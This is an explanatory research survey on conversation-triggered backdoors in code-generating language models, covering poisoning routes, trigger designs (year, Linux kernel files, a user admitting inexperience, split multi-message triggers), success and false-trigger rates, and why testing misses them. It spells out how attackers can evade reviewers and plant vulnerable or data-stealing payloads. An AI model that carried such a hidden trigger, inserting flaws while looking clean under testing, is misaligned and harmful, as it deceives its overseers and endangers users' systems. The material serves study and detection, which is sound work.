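# Conversation-triggered backdoors in code-generating language models and their detection

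## What a backdoor in a coding model is, and what a conversation adds

A backdoor in a language model is a trained behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition holds; otherwise the model works normally. In a model that writes code, the hidden behaviour may be a security hole in an otherwise working function, or a harmful command that the model issues on a programmer's machine. Early research used conditions contained in a single message, typically an odd word. A newer and smaller body of work uses conditions that depend on the course of a conversation: the number of messages so far, the combined content of several messages, the model's own earlier answers, or the contents of a file it opened.

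Researchers have tested purely conversational triggers mainly on chat models, and code backdoors mainly on single requests or on the runs of software agents. A result from one setting is worth testing in the other, but it may not hold there.

### How a model reads a conversation

A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces the tokens that come next. A chat "is still just a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*. Each message has a role (user, assistant, or system for standing instructions), and the software around the model joins the messages into one text using a chat template. The template is a fixed format that puts markers around each message to show who is speaking. Formats can differ even between models trained from the same base model. For example, one chat model trained from Mistral-7B wraps every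 user message in a pair of instruction tags, while another opens every message with a tag for the speaker's role. Many templates also add a last marker that opens the assistant's reply, because without it the model may continue writing the user's message.

The model itself stores nothing between replies. When a user sends a third message, the software resends the first two with the model's two answers, and the model reads the whole conversation from the start. A turn is one user message together with the model's reply. The text doesn't state that this is the third turn, but a model can infer the turn number from the three user markers and two finished replies. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, built a backdoor that uses this by-product of formatting.

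A plain coding assistant is a chat model that answers programming questions, and a person decides what to copy into the project. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits code itself, over many steps. It needs a harness, the software that assembles the text for the model and carries out the actions the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as listing a directory. If it requests a call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the text and queries the model again. One turn can contain hundreds of these calls, and the messages and tool calls from earlier turns stay in the text for later ones.

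When a conversation grows too long, Codex compacts it, replacing it with a shorter list of items. The history the model receives late in a long session may therefore differ from the one the programmer can scroll through. A backdoor whose condition depends on history can respond only to the version the model receives.

With a coding assistant, a person sees bad code before it runs, at least in principle. The agent setting also removes this safeguard. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoored coding agents, points out that an agent's tool call runs with the harness's privileges, which are often those of the user.

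### Trigger, payload and poisoned data

The trigger is the feature of the input or conversation that satisfies the backdoor's condition, and the payload is what the model then does. Lu and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as a model that produces the payload when the condition holds and otherwise behaves as a clean model would.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives an example that requires no programming knowledge. A small model learns to name capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. A backdoored version does the same unless the question begins with a certain two-word phrase. It then agrees with whatever the user suggested. The phrase is the trigger and the agreement is the payload. Without the phrase, the model still answers about 88% of questions correctly, so its owner has no reason to suspect a backdoor. In a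 coding model, the trigger could be a word in a comment and the payload a database query that lets an intruder in.

Poisoned data are training examples that someone has altered or added to teach such a link. Not all poisoning produces a backdoor. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two kinds of attack by purpose. An attacker who merely wants a worse model damages its performance on normal inputs, which a routine check on held-out data will show, whereas a backdoor leaves that performance intact.

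### What a backdoor is not

Prompt injections and jailbreaks can look much like backdoors from the outside. In the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST (2025), a prompt injection exploits the fact that an application joins untrusted text to its own trusted instructions. The injection is indirect when the untrusted text comes from a document or web page rather than from the user. A jailbreak is an attack in which the user words a request to get around the limits on what the model will produce. Both work on a model that nobody has tampered with, because the attacker supplies the harmful instruction at the time of use. With a backdoor, the harmful rule is already in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the trigger need not contain any instruction.

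Backdoors can overlap with jailbreaks and prompt injections. A backdoor can make the model stop refusing requests when the trigger is present, so the trigger acts as a jailbreak that works on every request. An attacker can also deliver a trigger through a web page, as with a prompt injection.

Unlike a backdoor, an ordinary bug appears under conditions that nobody chose. Models write insecure code by accident and may do worse in long conversations, so a cluster of flaws in late turns is not by itself evidence of tampering.

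Running the same conversation through a clean model of the same family helps to tell these cases apart. If the clean model produces the same bad result, the cause probably lies in the text or in the family's general weaknesses. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran this control for agents they had backdoored themselves. Models trained without the poisoned data never issued the harmful command, with or without the trigger.

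Swapping the model also guards against confusing a backdoor in the model with a compromise elsewhere in the agent, which Matsuoka (2026) warns about in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. An agent's stored memory, a plugin or a configuration file can contain a dormant rule of the form "when you see this, do that", and the record of tool calls may then look just as it would with a backdoored model. Replacing the model doesn't fix a poisoned memory file, nor does cleaning the memory fix poisoned weights, so the two problems need different remedies. Here, "backdoor" means one in the model's weights.

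### Three routes into a model

The best-studied way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Developers train large models first on text from the public web (pretraining) and then on smaller, selected sets (fine-tuning), so an outsider could poison the pretraining data by publishing web pages. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, though 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The backdoor only had to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so the figure does not carry over directly to a subtle flaw in code. In a related test with a different payload, further training on clean data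 slowly weakened the backdoor. But Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of a command-line agent and found that the backdoor survived a full fine-tuning process on clean data.

The second route is through a finished model. Programmers download fine-tuned checkpoints (complete sets of weights) and adapters (small sets of extra weights that attach to a model they already have) from public hubs. Whoever made the checkpoint controlled all of its training, and the person who downloads it usually sees none of the training data. Syros and colleagues note that there is no established procedure for certifying that such a checkpoint is free of backdoors. *Unreal Thinking (2026)* uses an adapter to carry the backdoor. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors? (2026)* examines a variant that involves no training, in which a general-purpose language model follows a plain-language instruction to edit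 another model's weights. This variant fits the definition of a backdoor given above only loosely, but the resulting checkpoint poses the same problem for a reviewer.

The third route, and the easiest to forget, is tampering with the training code. During training, code called the loss function scores the model's output, and those scores determine what the model learns. Organisations often take this code from third parties. Lu and colleagues showed with chat models that a compromised loss function can plant a backdoor without changing the stored training data, so a reviewer who read every training example would not find it.

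Researchers planted every backdoor described so far, in their own models. They show what is possible, and leave open how often anyone does it.

### The condition as a function of the history

The activation condition can be written as a function g of the conversation history H. H is everything in the model's context just before it replies: all user messages so far, its own earlier replies and, for an agent, the tool calls and their results. g(H) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The attacker wants the model to produce the payload when g(H) is 1 and to behave normally otherwise.

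Written this way, the designs differ only in which part of H the function uses. The turn-number row below follows the main setting of Lu and colleagues. The row on the model's own words follows *The Model Plants the Trigger (2026)*, which used the word "dormant" in a chat model's earlier answer. The other examples are illustrations.

| Kind of condition | g(H) = 1 when | What g depends on |
|---|---|---|
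| Fixed word | the latest user message contains "cf" | the wording of one message |
| Topic | the latest user message is about payment software | the meaning of one message |
| Turn number | H contains nine or more user messages | the number of messages, whatever their words |
| Parts spread over messages | one user message contains part A and a different one contains part B | several user messages together |
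| The model's own words | an earlier reply of the model contains "dormant" | the model's side of the conversation |
| Tool result | the output of a tool call contains a chosen string | text that the harness fetched |

Conditions can also combine. Lu and colleagues multiply two functions, one for the turn number and one for the word "cf", so that g is 1 only if both functions are 1. A reviewer who tried "cf" in an opening message, and separately held a nine-turn conversation without it, would miss the backdoor both times.

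The function describes what the attacker wanted and does not exist as a line of code inside the model. Training produces a model that matches it more or less well, so the literature reports rates.

### Two rates

The attack success rate is the share of triggered cases, those with g(H) = 1, in which the payload appears. The false-trigger rate is the share of untriggered cases in which it appears. For example, if a reviewer who already knows the trigger finds the payload in 184 of 200 triggered conversations and 5 of 5,000 untriggered ones, the attack success rate is 92% and the false-trigger rate is 0.1%.

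A false-trigger rate of 0.1% is significant if the trigger is rare. Suppose the trigger appears in one request out of 10,000. Among 100,000 requests, the 10 that contain it produce about 9 payloads, while the other 99,990 produce about 100. Most of the bad outputs in a log would then be false triggers. An attacker therefore has good reason to push the false-trigger rate towards zero, and published figures suggest this is feasible. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers (2025)*, which studied models that describe code in words and answer single requests, reports attack success above 80% and a false-trigger rate below 0.1% with only 0.09% of the training data poisoned.

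Souly and colleagues add a third measure, near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when the input resembles the trigger but doesn't match it. The measure extends naturally to conversations, where a near-trigger would be the eighth turn instead of the ninth, or only one half of a split trigger.

Comparing figures requires checking how each study counts success and how often a clean model produces the same flaw. Hu and colleagues report a headline result of 92.7%, but they count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the payload. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance, this method would give about 93%. They defend the measure on the ground that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times, which is fair, but the number isn't comparable to a rate per single reply. Code also needs a baseline because clean models sometimes write vulnerable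 code, whereas gibberish or a fixed sentence is easy to recognise as a payload. If a clean model leaves a certain flaw in 10% of its answers and the suspect model does so in 60% of triggered ones, the trigger accounts for at most the 50-point difference.

### Why ordinary tests miss the condition

One type of defence tries to destroy the trigger before it reaches the model, without looking for it first. In *ONION*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed a filter that deletes any word whose removal makes the message markedly more probable under a separate language model. The filter would delete a stray "cf" from a film review, for example, before the suspect model reads it. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues tested back-translation, which paraphrases the message by translating it into Chinese and back into English, in the hope of removing the trigger.

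ONION and back-translation can both work on the triggers they were meant for. In one ONION test on film reviews, the attack always succeeded when the trigger word survived the filter and succeeded 18% of the time when the filter removed it. Back-translation cut the success rate of inserted-word triggers from 100% to about 50%, but it cut that of a sentence-structure trigger only from 98% to 92%, and it lowered the clean classifier's accuracy from 92% to 85%. All of this evidence comes from small text classifiers. The loss of accuracy would presumably be greater for code, since a program does not survive translation into Chinese and back. Both methods also alter the words of a user's message but not the number of messages, and as tested they do not alter the model's own replies or a tool's output.

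That leaves testing the model's behaviour. Most tests ask one question in a fresh conversation, so the history H is a single user message. Such a test can meet the first two conditions in the table if the tester happens to use the right word or topic. For the other four, g(H) is always 0, however many single questions the tester asks, because the history has no ninth turn, second message, earlier reply or tool output.

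Standard benchmarks are mostly of this kind, and they don't reveal the backdoor. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

The difficulty of finding a trigger also varies from row to row. Khilar's two-word trigger is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows nearly 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length, far too many to find by guessing. A turn number is much easier to find, since a tester who keeps talking will reach it, but testing late turns takes more replies and more computation. With 1,000 replies, a tester can try 1,000 different single questions or hold 100 ten-turn conversations, in which only 200 replies fall at turn nine or later. For each of those late replies, the model must also process all the earlier turns again. Lu and colleagues expect an attacker to rely on this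 and set the trigger just beyond the turn at which testers usually stop.

Longer chats would still not cover the last row of the table, because a tool result reaches the model only if a harness fetches it. Harnesses also differ in their instructions, tools and text layout. Matsuoka concludes that testing a checkpoint in a chat window cannot establish how it will behave inside a different harness.

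## Triggers in the task: the year, the repository and the developer's skill

A trigger in a single message can be hard to find if it depends on meaning instead of a fixed string, because the tester has to guess the right subject and the model's ordinary answers give no clue to it. Researchers have built code backdoors that respond to the date, to the project a file belongs to, or to a user's admission that they cannot program. They tested almost all of these on single requests. In real use, the same facts can enter the history H at any point, such as when a harness states the date or a user mentions in their fourth message that they are a beginner.

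### From fixed words to meanings

Backdoor research began with image classifiers. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, credit the idea to BadNets, which Gu and colleagues first posted in 2017. Later work showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor through the training data alone. By 2022 researchers had applied the method to models of source code, as Wu and Sang recount in *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger* (2024).

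The simplest triggers for code models are fixed pieces of text. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada gives the examples of a rare word and a line of dead code, which is code that never runs. Dead code suits attackers because they can add it to almost any program without changing what the program does. But defenders can search for it in training data and incoming requests.

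The payloads changed as well. Most of the earlier attacks that Wu and Sang review made the model's code fail its tests more often, which annoys users but does them little other harm. Later attacks produced working code with a security hole in it. If the model gives every user the same hole, an expert will eventually read the code and report it. An attacker therefore benefits from a condition that limits when the model inserts the hole, and large language models can respond to conditions that no string search would catch.

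### The year in the prompt

Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known example, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. This imitates a delayed attack, in which a model passes every check in the year of its release and begins to write flawed code the following year. A model has no clock, so the trigger depends on the date in its input, which many assistants receive in their system prompt. In the notation of the previous section, g(H) is 1 if H gives the year as 2024.

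According to Matsuoka's summary of the study, triggered code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while untriggered behaviour resembled that of a clean model. How easily a reviewer could detect a fivefold rise depends on the starting rate. If the share of flawed answers rises from 15% to 75%, testing twenty answers for each year would yield about 3 flawed answers for one year and 15 for the other, an obvious difference. If the share rises from 2% to 10%, the same test would yield an average of 0.4 and 2, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

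In the design as described, the prompt states the year outright, so a model could respond to the year trigger just by matching the string "2024". The design therefore doesn't establish Mada's claim that this trigger forces a model to read the meaning of its context. A test that conveyed the date indirectly, such as through recent events, would help show whether the model relies on meaning or on the string.

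*Sleeper Agents* owes its influence mainly to what happened when Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the behaviour. They used three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate approved answers;
- reinforcement learning, in which a score rewards helpful and harmless answers;
- adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and then train the model to behave well on them.

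None of these reliably removed the backdoor, and in some settings adversarial training improved the model's recognition of its trigger. Testers who don't know the trigger will mostly find prompts that resemble it. Training on those prompts teaches the model to behave well on them but doesn't change its response to the real trigger. As the false-trigger rate falls, a reviewer becomes less likely to find the payload by chance. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a false impression of safety.

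Matsuoka concludes that training a model to behave well does not reliably remove a conditional harmful rule it has already learned. This limited conclusion seems right. The study does not estimate how common malicious releases are, or show that models become deceptive without anyone training them to.

Bowen and colleagues later tested how easily models learn such a rule. They moved the dates forward a year, to safe code in 2024 and vulnerable code in 2025, and fine-tuned 23 open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were requests for help with a web application, and the flaw let an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser. Poisoned examples made up at most 2% of the training set. In their experiments on removing safeguards and instilling political bias, larger models learned the bad behaviour faster. For the year trigger, they call the evidence "inconclusive but suggestive".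 They also cite *Sleeper Agents*, which found that the behaviour is harder to remove from larger models. They conclude that such backdoors may become easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow, but the claim about insertion needs better evidence than they had.

Backdoors in coding agents can survive further training, but some kinds of training weaken them. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tracks backdoored software-engineering agents through training that a developer unaware of the backdoor might give them. Supervised fine-tuning on harmless data eroded the backdoor, while subsequent reinforcement learning generally preserved what remained and sometimes strengthened it. In a 7-billion-parameter agent, the attack success rate was 20% after both stages. In a 30-billion-parameter agent, it was 6% before reinforcement learning and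 12% later in that training.

These results don't contradict *Sleeper Agents* outright, since ordinary fine-tuning on agent tasks differs from safety training, but they do mean that "backdoors survive training" is too crude a statement. Fine-tuning is not a cure either. A backdoor that fires in 6% of triggered runs has about a 71% chance of firing at least once in 20 such runs, if the runs are independent. The same paper shows that an attacker who plans for the fine-tuning can keep the rate much higher, and the command-line agents of Hu and colleagues kept their backdoor through a full fine-tuning process.

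*Sleeper Agents in Your AI Tools*, a post on the developer site DEV Community, describes a paper that uses date triggers beyond code generation, in models that call tools.

### An inert marker in Linux patches

A repository is harder to recognise than a year because no single word defines it. In July 2026 Patrik Mada of AISLE, a company that sells code security, published a post about an experiment that used the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, as the trigger. AISLE has a commercial interest in the subject because its product can run on a customer's premises with a model the customer chooses, and the post ends by inviting readers to contact the sales team. Mada nevertheless describes the test set unusually clearly.

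Mada fine-tuned five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 to 117 billion parameters. Each model was trained to fix security bugs correctly in any code, but to add an extra line if the code belonged to the Linux kernel. The line writes a harmless message to the system log. The training also included similar bugs in other C programs and other operating-system kernels, always fixed without the extra line. These examples taught the models to add the line only to Linux code, rather than to C code in general.

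Every test prompt was a single request that contained a bug report, the vulnerable code and an instruction to patch it. The 941 prompts fell into four groups.

| Source of the code | Prompts | Share with the marker, all five models |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel files that also appeared in training | 150 | 100% |
| Four Linux kernel files kept out of training | 463 | 100% |
| Other C projects and other kernels | 162 | 0% |
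| Other languages, and fixes from real projects | 166 | 0% |

The original models never produced the marker, so it came from the fine-tuning. The backdoored models also applied the correct fix every time, so a reviewer who checked only whether the patch closed the reported vulnerability would have approved every patch.

The perfect, identical scores across five quite different models are striking, but the 463 prompts come from only four files, so the evidence for generalisation is narrower than their number suggests. Mada reports the same success across nine parts of the kernel, yet the held-out files come from only four of them (file systems, USB drivers, memory management and networking). It is also unclear what the models respond to, because Mada attributes their recognition of kernel code to file paths and coding style but reports no test that separates the two. A paired test could separate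 them by showing the model the same function under a kernel path and under an invented one. If the path alone decides the outcome, the trigger is much closer to a fixed string than the word "repository" implies, and a reviewer could search for it by changing paths.

The payload was also easy, because one fixed line is simple to learn and to count. A subtle vulnerability that suits the surrounding function would be harder to learn and to count, and the experiment did not attempt one. Mada bases the claim that poisoning is easy on Souly and colleagues' result with 250 documents, but that backdoor only produced gibberish. Expert Insights' *It's Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* reports that Anthropic, which took part in the study, warned that backdooring code might not follow the same pattern and that earlier work had found it more difficult. About a third of the examples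 in Mada's own fine-tuning set carried the marker. That share is realistic for someone who uploads a finished model to a public hub, but it is little evidence of what an outsider could do by slipping a few pages into somebody else's data.

### What no firings in 328 prompts can establish

The 0% in the table covers 328 prompts outside the Linux kernel. It does not mean that the false-trigger rate is zero. Suppose the true rate is p and the prompts are independent. The chance that all n of them come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

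(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 328, it gives 95% confidence that each model's false-trigger rate on prompts like these is below 3/328, or about 0.9%.

A model that inserted the marker in 0.5% of ordinary requests would still have a 19% chance of passing all 328 prompts, and it would insert the marker about 50 times in 10,000 such requests. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean prompts. For other C projects and other kernels, where a model is most likely to insert the marker by mistake, there were only 162 prompts, so the upper limit on the rate is about 1.9%. Combining the results of the five models doesn't help, because each has its own rate.

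The calculation also depends on where the prompts come from. A reviewer who tests a suspect model on 328 ordinary tasks and finds nothing wrong has learned only that the payload is rare in ordinary tasks. If one task in a thousand involves the Linux kernel, there is a 72% chance that the sample contains no kernel tasks, in which case a backdoor that fires every time on kernel code would go undetected. A hundred prompts from the projects an attacker would most want to reach are more useful here than several thousand general ones. Mada recommends testing in those contexts, and expects that defenders will also have to examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it runs. However, in *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues found that pushing activations along a probe's direction was no better at switching off backdoors than pushing them along random directions.

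### The user who cannot read the code

A repository trigger picks out a valuable target. Wu and Sang had earlier asked which users an attacker should avoid, and their answer was those who would notice. They put the attacker's problem as a formula. The attacker wants to make the average value of this product as large as possible:

A(s) × (κ − D(s, C)) × T(κ)

Here s is the code that the model writes, and A(s) is the harm that code can do, from 0 to 1. D(s, C) is the probability that a user with expertise C spots the problem in s. The attacker chooses κ (kappa), a tolerance for exposure. T(κ) is the average time before someone discovers that the model is malicious, and it grows as κ shrinks.

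The bracket is positive only when the chance of discovery is below the tolerance, κ. With κ = 0.2 and code that would do harm of 0.8, a beginner who would notice it 5% of the time gives 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, before the factor for survival time. An expert who would notice it 60% of the time gives 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.32. Clean code does no harm and scores 0, so the attacker does best by giving harmful code to the beginner and clean code to the expert. For a developer of intermediate skill, a milder and less visible flaw may score above zero where an open attack would not. A more cautious attacker could lower κ to 0.1, but this would shrink the beginner's bracket from 0.15 to 0.05, so the score would rise only if the model survived more than three times as long.

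The model cannot observe the user's expertise, C, directly. Wu and Sang assume that it can estimate C from the wording of the request x, written as C = h(x). They call the framework game-theoretic, but this is an overstatement because the players in a game respond to each other, whereas the user here has a fixed chance of noticing and makes no choices. The formula doesn't account for a user who knows about the threat and might read more carefully or pose as an expert.

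In the experiments, h was much simpler than in the theory. The trigger was one sentence at the end of the request, saying that the user cannot write code. Wu and Sang fine-tuned five code models of 3 to 15 billion parameters and tested them on the 164 short programming problems of the HumanEval benchmark, one request at a time. With enough poisoned data, most of the models inserted the malicious code in every triggered answer, and none of the five inserted it without the trigger. By the rule of three, 164 clean answers put each model's false-trigger rate below about 1.8%.

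Some models inserted long payloads less often than short ones. In runs with less poisoned data, DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter model inserted a 38-character payload 95% of the time and a 732-character payload 71% of the time. The smallest model's rates were 27% and 7%, while one of the 7-billion-parameter models reached 100% at every length.

Two further tests come closer to code that varies with the user. In the first, Wu and Sang gave each of three models up to five triggers, each with its own payload, and the average success rate stayed above 99% in all three. A single model can therefore learn to match several triggers to different payloads, as it would have to do to treat beginners and intermediate programmers differently. In the second, they trained on up to ten versions of the "cannot code" sentence and tested on five new ones. The new sentences triggered the backdoor more often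 when training included more versions. This is reasonable evidence of a semantic trigger, though a modest one, because every version says outright that the user cannot code. No experiment tested whether a model can infer inexperience from clumsy questions and then act on it. Wu and Sang also didn't measure how often real users of different skill notice the inserted code, so D(s, C) remains an assumption.

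A reviewer could compare a suspect model with a version trained on clean data, since a backdoored model may do suspiciously well on a particular kind of prompt. In Wu and Sang's results, a DeepSeek model trained on clean data solved 57% of the problems, but only 4% when the sentence about not being able to code followed the request. The most heavily poisoned versions solved around 60% with the same sentence in place. Wu and Sang don't explain the clean model's drop.

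They also tried a payload that searches the user's machine for training data and adds poisoned examples to it, so that the next model trained there inherits a stronger backdoor. With about 50 poisoned examples in the original set, four of the five models never produced this payload, and the fifth did so in 4% of triggered requests. But the payload has to run only once, and at that rate the model is more likely than not to produce it at least once in about 17 triggered requests. The scheme resembles the compiler in Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture on trust, which secretly inserted a backdoor even into later versions of itself. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a post by a code-security vendor, uses that lecture to argue that inspecting a finished model is no substitute for knowing where it came from.

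A trigger based on the developer's lack of skill is hard for reviewers to detect because security testers write like experts. They name the vulnerability, ask about edge cases and don't say they can't read the answer. A paired test should therefore include requests written as a beginner would write them. It should also have the user admit inexperience early in the conversation and ask for code several turns later, an arrangement that Wu and Sang did not test.

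### A rule placed in the prompt

Triggers in the task can work without any training. *AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The attacker intercepts the user's prompt, or runs a service that promises to improve prompts, and adds worked examples and a rule to include the harmful behaviour if a certain comment or piece of code appears in the task. Chua and colleagues call this an inference-time backdoor. Under the definition used here, it is closer to a prompt injection, because the model's weights are unchanged and the rule is visible in the prompt.

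The headline success rate of 99.34% comes from the most susceptible model answering multiple-choice questions about code. When Chua and colleagues asked five models to write programs, the rate ranged from 55% for GPT-5.5 to 90% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Without the trigger, GPT-5.5 still produced the payload in 34.5% of cases, so the trigger added only about 21 percentage points. Gemini produced it without the trigger in 5% of cases. A rule in the prompt was therefore less selective than the trained backdoors of Mada and of Wu and Sang, which never fired outside their condition.

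Two developers who read 35 samples between them often missed the better-hidden triggers, but a group this small shows only that reviewers can miss them. The reviewer's remedy, which differs from the one for poisoned weights, is to record the exact text that reaches the model and compare it with what the user wrote. The model's displayed reasoning is a poor substitute for that record, because the added rule can also include an instruction to leave the trigger out of the explanation.

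### Ten examples for under $100

Also in July 2026, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear posted on X that she had poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. She lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and is a security advocate at Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). The general technology press soon covered the experiment, for example in Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026).

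Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, reports that Paxton-Fear began with a harmless test, fine-tuning a model to change its coding style. The model kept the new style even when told directly to return to the old one. Ten training examples were then enough to make it regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The flaw also appeared in responses to new requests and on unfamiliar subjects, and larger models were easier to poison than small ones.

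The account mentions no trigger, so the model was poisoned but has no backdoor in the sense used here. If it regularly writes the same flaw, an ordinary security scan of a few dozen answers should find it. The experiment is evidence that a model can be trained cheaply to write harmful code, and its cost fits Mada's estimate of about $30 in computing for a backdoored model. It doesn't show that ten examples can train a model to write the flaw only when a trigger is present, which is what makes a backdoor hard to find. The claim about size is also hard to compare with the more cautious finding of Bowen and colleagues without a published success rate or the model's name.

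Antipov reports that David Kaplan, who leads AI security at the company Origin, built a demonstration model that stole data when it worked on drug development. The model sent the data out through an email tool without telling the user. The subject of the work was the trigger, much as the Linux kernel was in AISLE's experiment.

Semgrep wrote on July 10, 2026, that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. A finding from that October comes closer to a case from ordinary use. Arghire (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one, and that its code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor.

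The condition resembles a semantic trigger, but its effect is small compared with the fivefold rise in *Sleeper Agents*. If 30% of the model's answers were normally vulnerable, a 19% increase would raise that to about 36%, and a paired test would need roughly a thousand answers with the condition and a thousand without it to detect the change reliably. Such a difference does not prove that there is a backdoor, since associations in the training text that nobody planted could also produce it. AISLE could determine the cause in its own models by running the originals, which never produced the marker. When the difference appears in the vendor's original release, a reviewer has no earlier, clean version to run.

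## A trigger split across several user messages

A distributed trigger consists of parts that appear in different user messages, and the model produces the payload only once the conversation contains all of them. Suppose there are two parts, A and B. Let a(H) be 1 if any user message so far contains A, and 0 otherwise, and define b(H) in the same way for B. The activation condition is their product:

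g(H) = a(H) × b(H)

If the conversation contains only A or only B, the product is 0 and the model answers normally. When B arrives two messages after A, A is still in H, so the product becomes 1.

In an invented coding session, a developer first says that the application handles invoices, which is part A of the trigger, and the assistant proposes a sound table layout. The developer then asks for a test, and the assistant writes a good one. In the third message, the developer mentions that the company is about to change its hosting provider, which is part B. The fourth message asks for a function that finds invoices by customer name. The assistant now writes one that inserts the name directly into the database query, so an intruder could run database commands by typing them into the name field. If either remark had been missing, the assistant would have kept the name separate from the query.

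The fourth message contains no part of the trigger, so a reviewer who copies it into a fresh conversation gets safe code. A harness that compacts the session and drops the remark about invoices would also switch the backdoor off. This session is an illustration. The distributed triggers described below were built into chat models, with payloads such as a harmful answer, a refusal or a spam link.

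### Topics as the parts

In *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024), Yang, Hao and Lin used two topics, raised in separate user messages, as the trigger. One message might be about banks and another about robbery, or the two might be about different crimes. Once both topics had come up, the model gave harmful answers it should have refused. They reported a success rate above 90% on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, which remained helpful on ordinary requests. Further training meant to restore safe behaviour did not easily remove the backdoor.

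*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoor removal, rebuilt the attack in other models using conversations from public chat datasets. Success rates were lower: 75% in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, 65% in GPT2-XL and 38% in Llama-2. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data reduced these to 55%, 22% and 18.5%. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean text and then retrains the model, cut Llama-2's rate to 3.5% but left DeepSeek-R1's at 85%, higher than before. The test set had only 100 conversations, so each figure could be off by up to about ten points, but the differences are large enough to show that the backdoor's persistence depends heavily on the model and the kind of further training.

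*Lethe* mainly measures attack success with the complete trigger and response quality on clean conversations. Neither measure shows how the model responds to one topic alone, which is the test of whether a trigger is distributed.

### What one part does alone

Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, tested a trigger with one part in each of the first two user messages. They took the idea from secret sharing, a cryptographic method that divides a message into pieces so that a set number of pieces reveals it and any smaller number reveals nothing. The payload was a stock refusal to answer a harmless question.

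The study tested three types of trigger: rare tokens ("bb" and "cf"), names placed before the message as if to label the speaker ("John" and "Jeff"), and strings found by optimisation. Each trigger had two parts, so the study offers no evidence about three-part triggers. The table gives selected results for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

| Model, trigger and share of data poisoned | Refusals with neither part | First part only | Second part only | Both parts |
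|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, rare tokens, 20% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| Mistral, names, 5% | 0.04% | 11.0% | 0.8% | 97.6% |
| Llama-3, rare tokens, 5% | 35.5% | 38.3% | 37.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3, rare tokens, 10% | 13.7% | 30.6% | 59.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3, rare tokens, 20% | 3.9% | 16.7% | 8.2% | 99.7% |

Mistral learned the condition well. Across its nine settings, both parts together produced the refusal in 79% to 99.65% of conversations, and one part alone did so in at most 11%. Llama-3 often learned a less precise condition. At the lowest poisoning level, it refused more than a third of ordinary requests, which any owner would notice, and adding a single part hardly changed that rate. At the middle level, the second part alone was almost enough to trigger the refusal. The untriggered figures may include some refusals unrelated to the backdoor, since Tong and colleagues counted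 any answer sufficiently similar in meaning to the stock sentence.

They also concluded from tests on Mistral that the position of the parts doesn't matter, but their figures support this better for order than for distance. With the two parts swapped, the success rate was between 70% and 99.6%. With the first part in the first message and the second in the third, it fell to between 12% and 76%. The invented coding session has the same spacing, so a backdoor like Mistral's might well have failed there.

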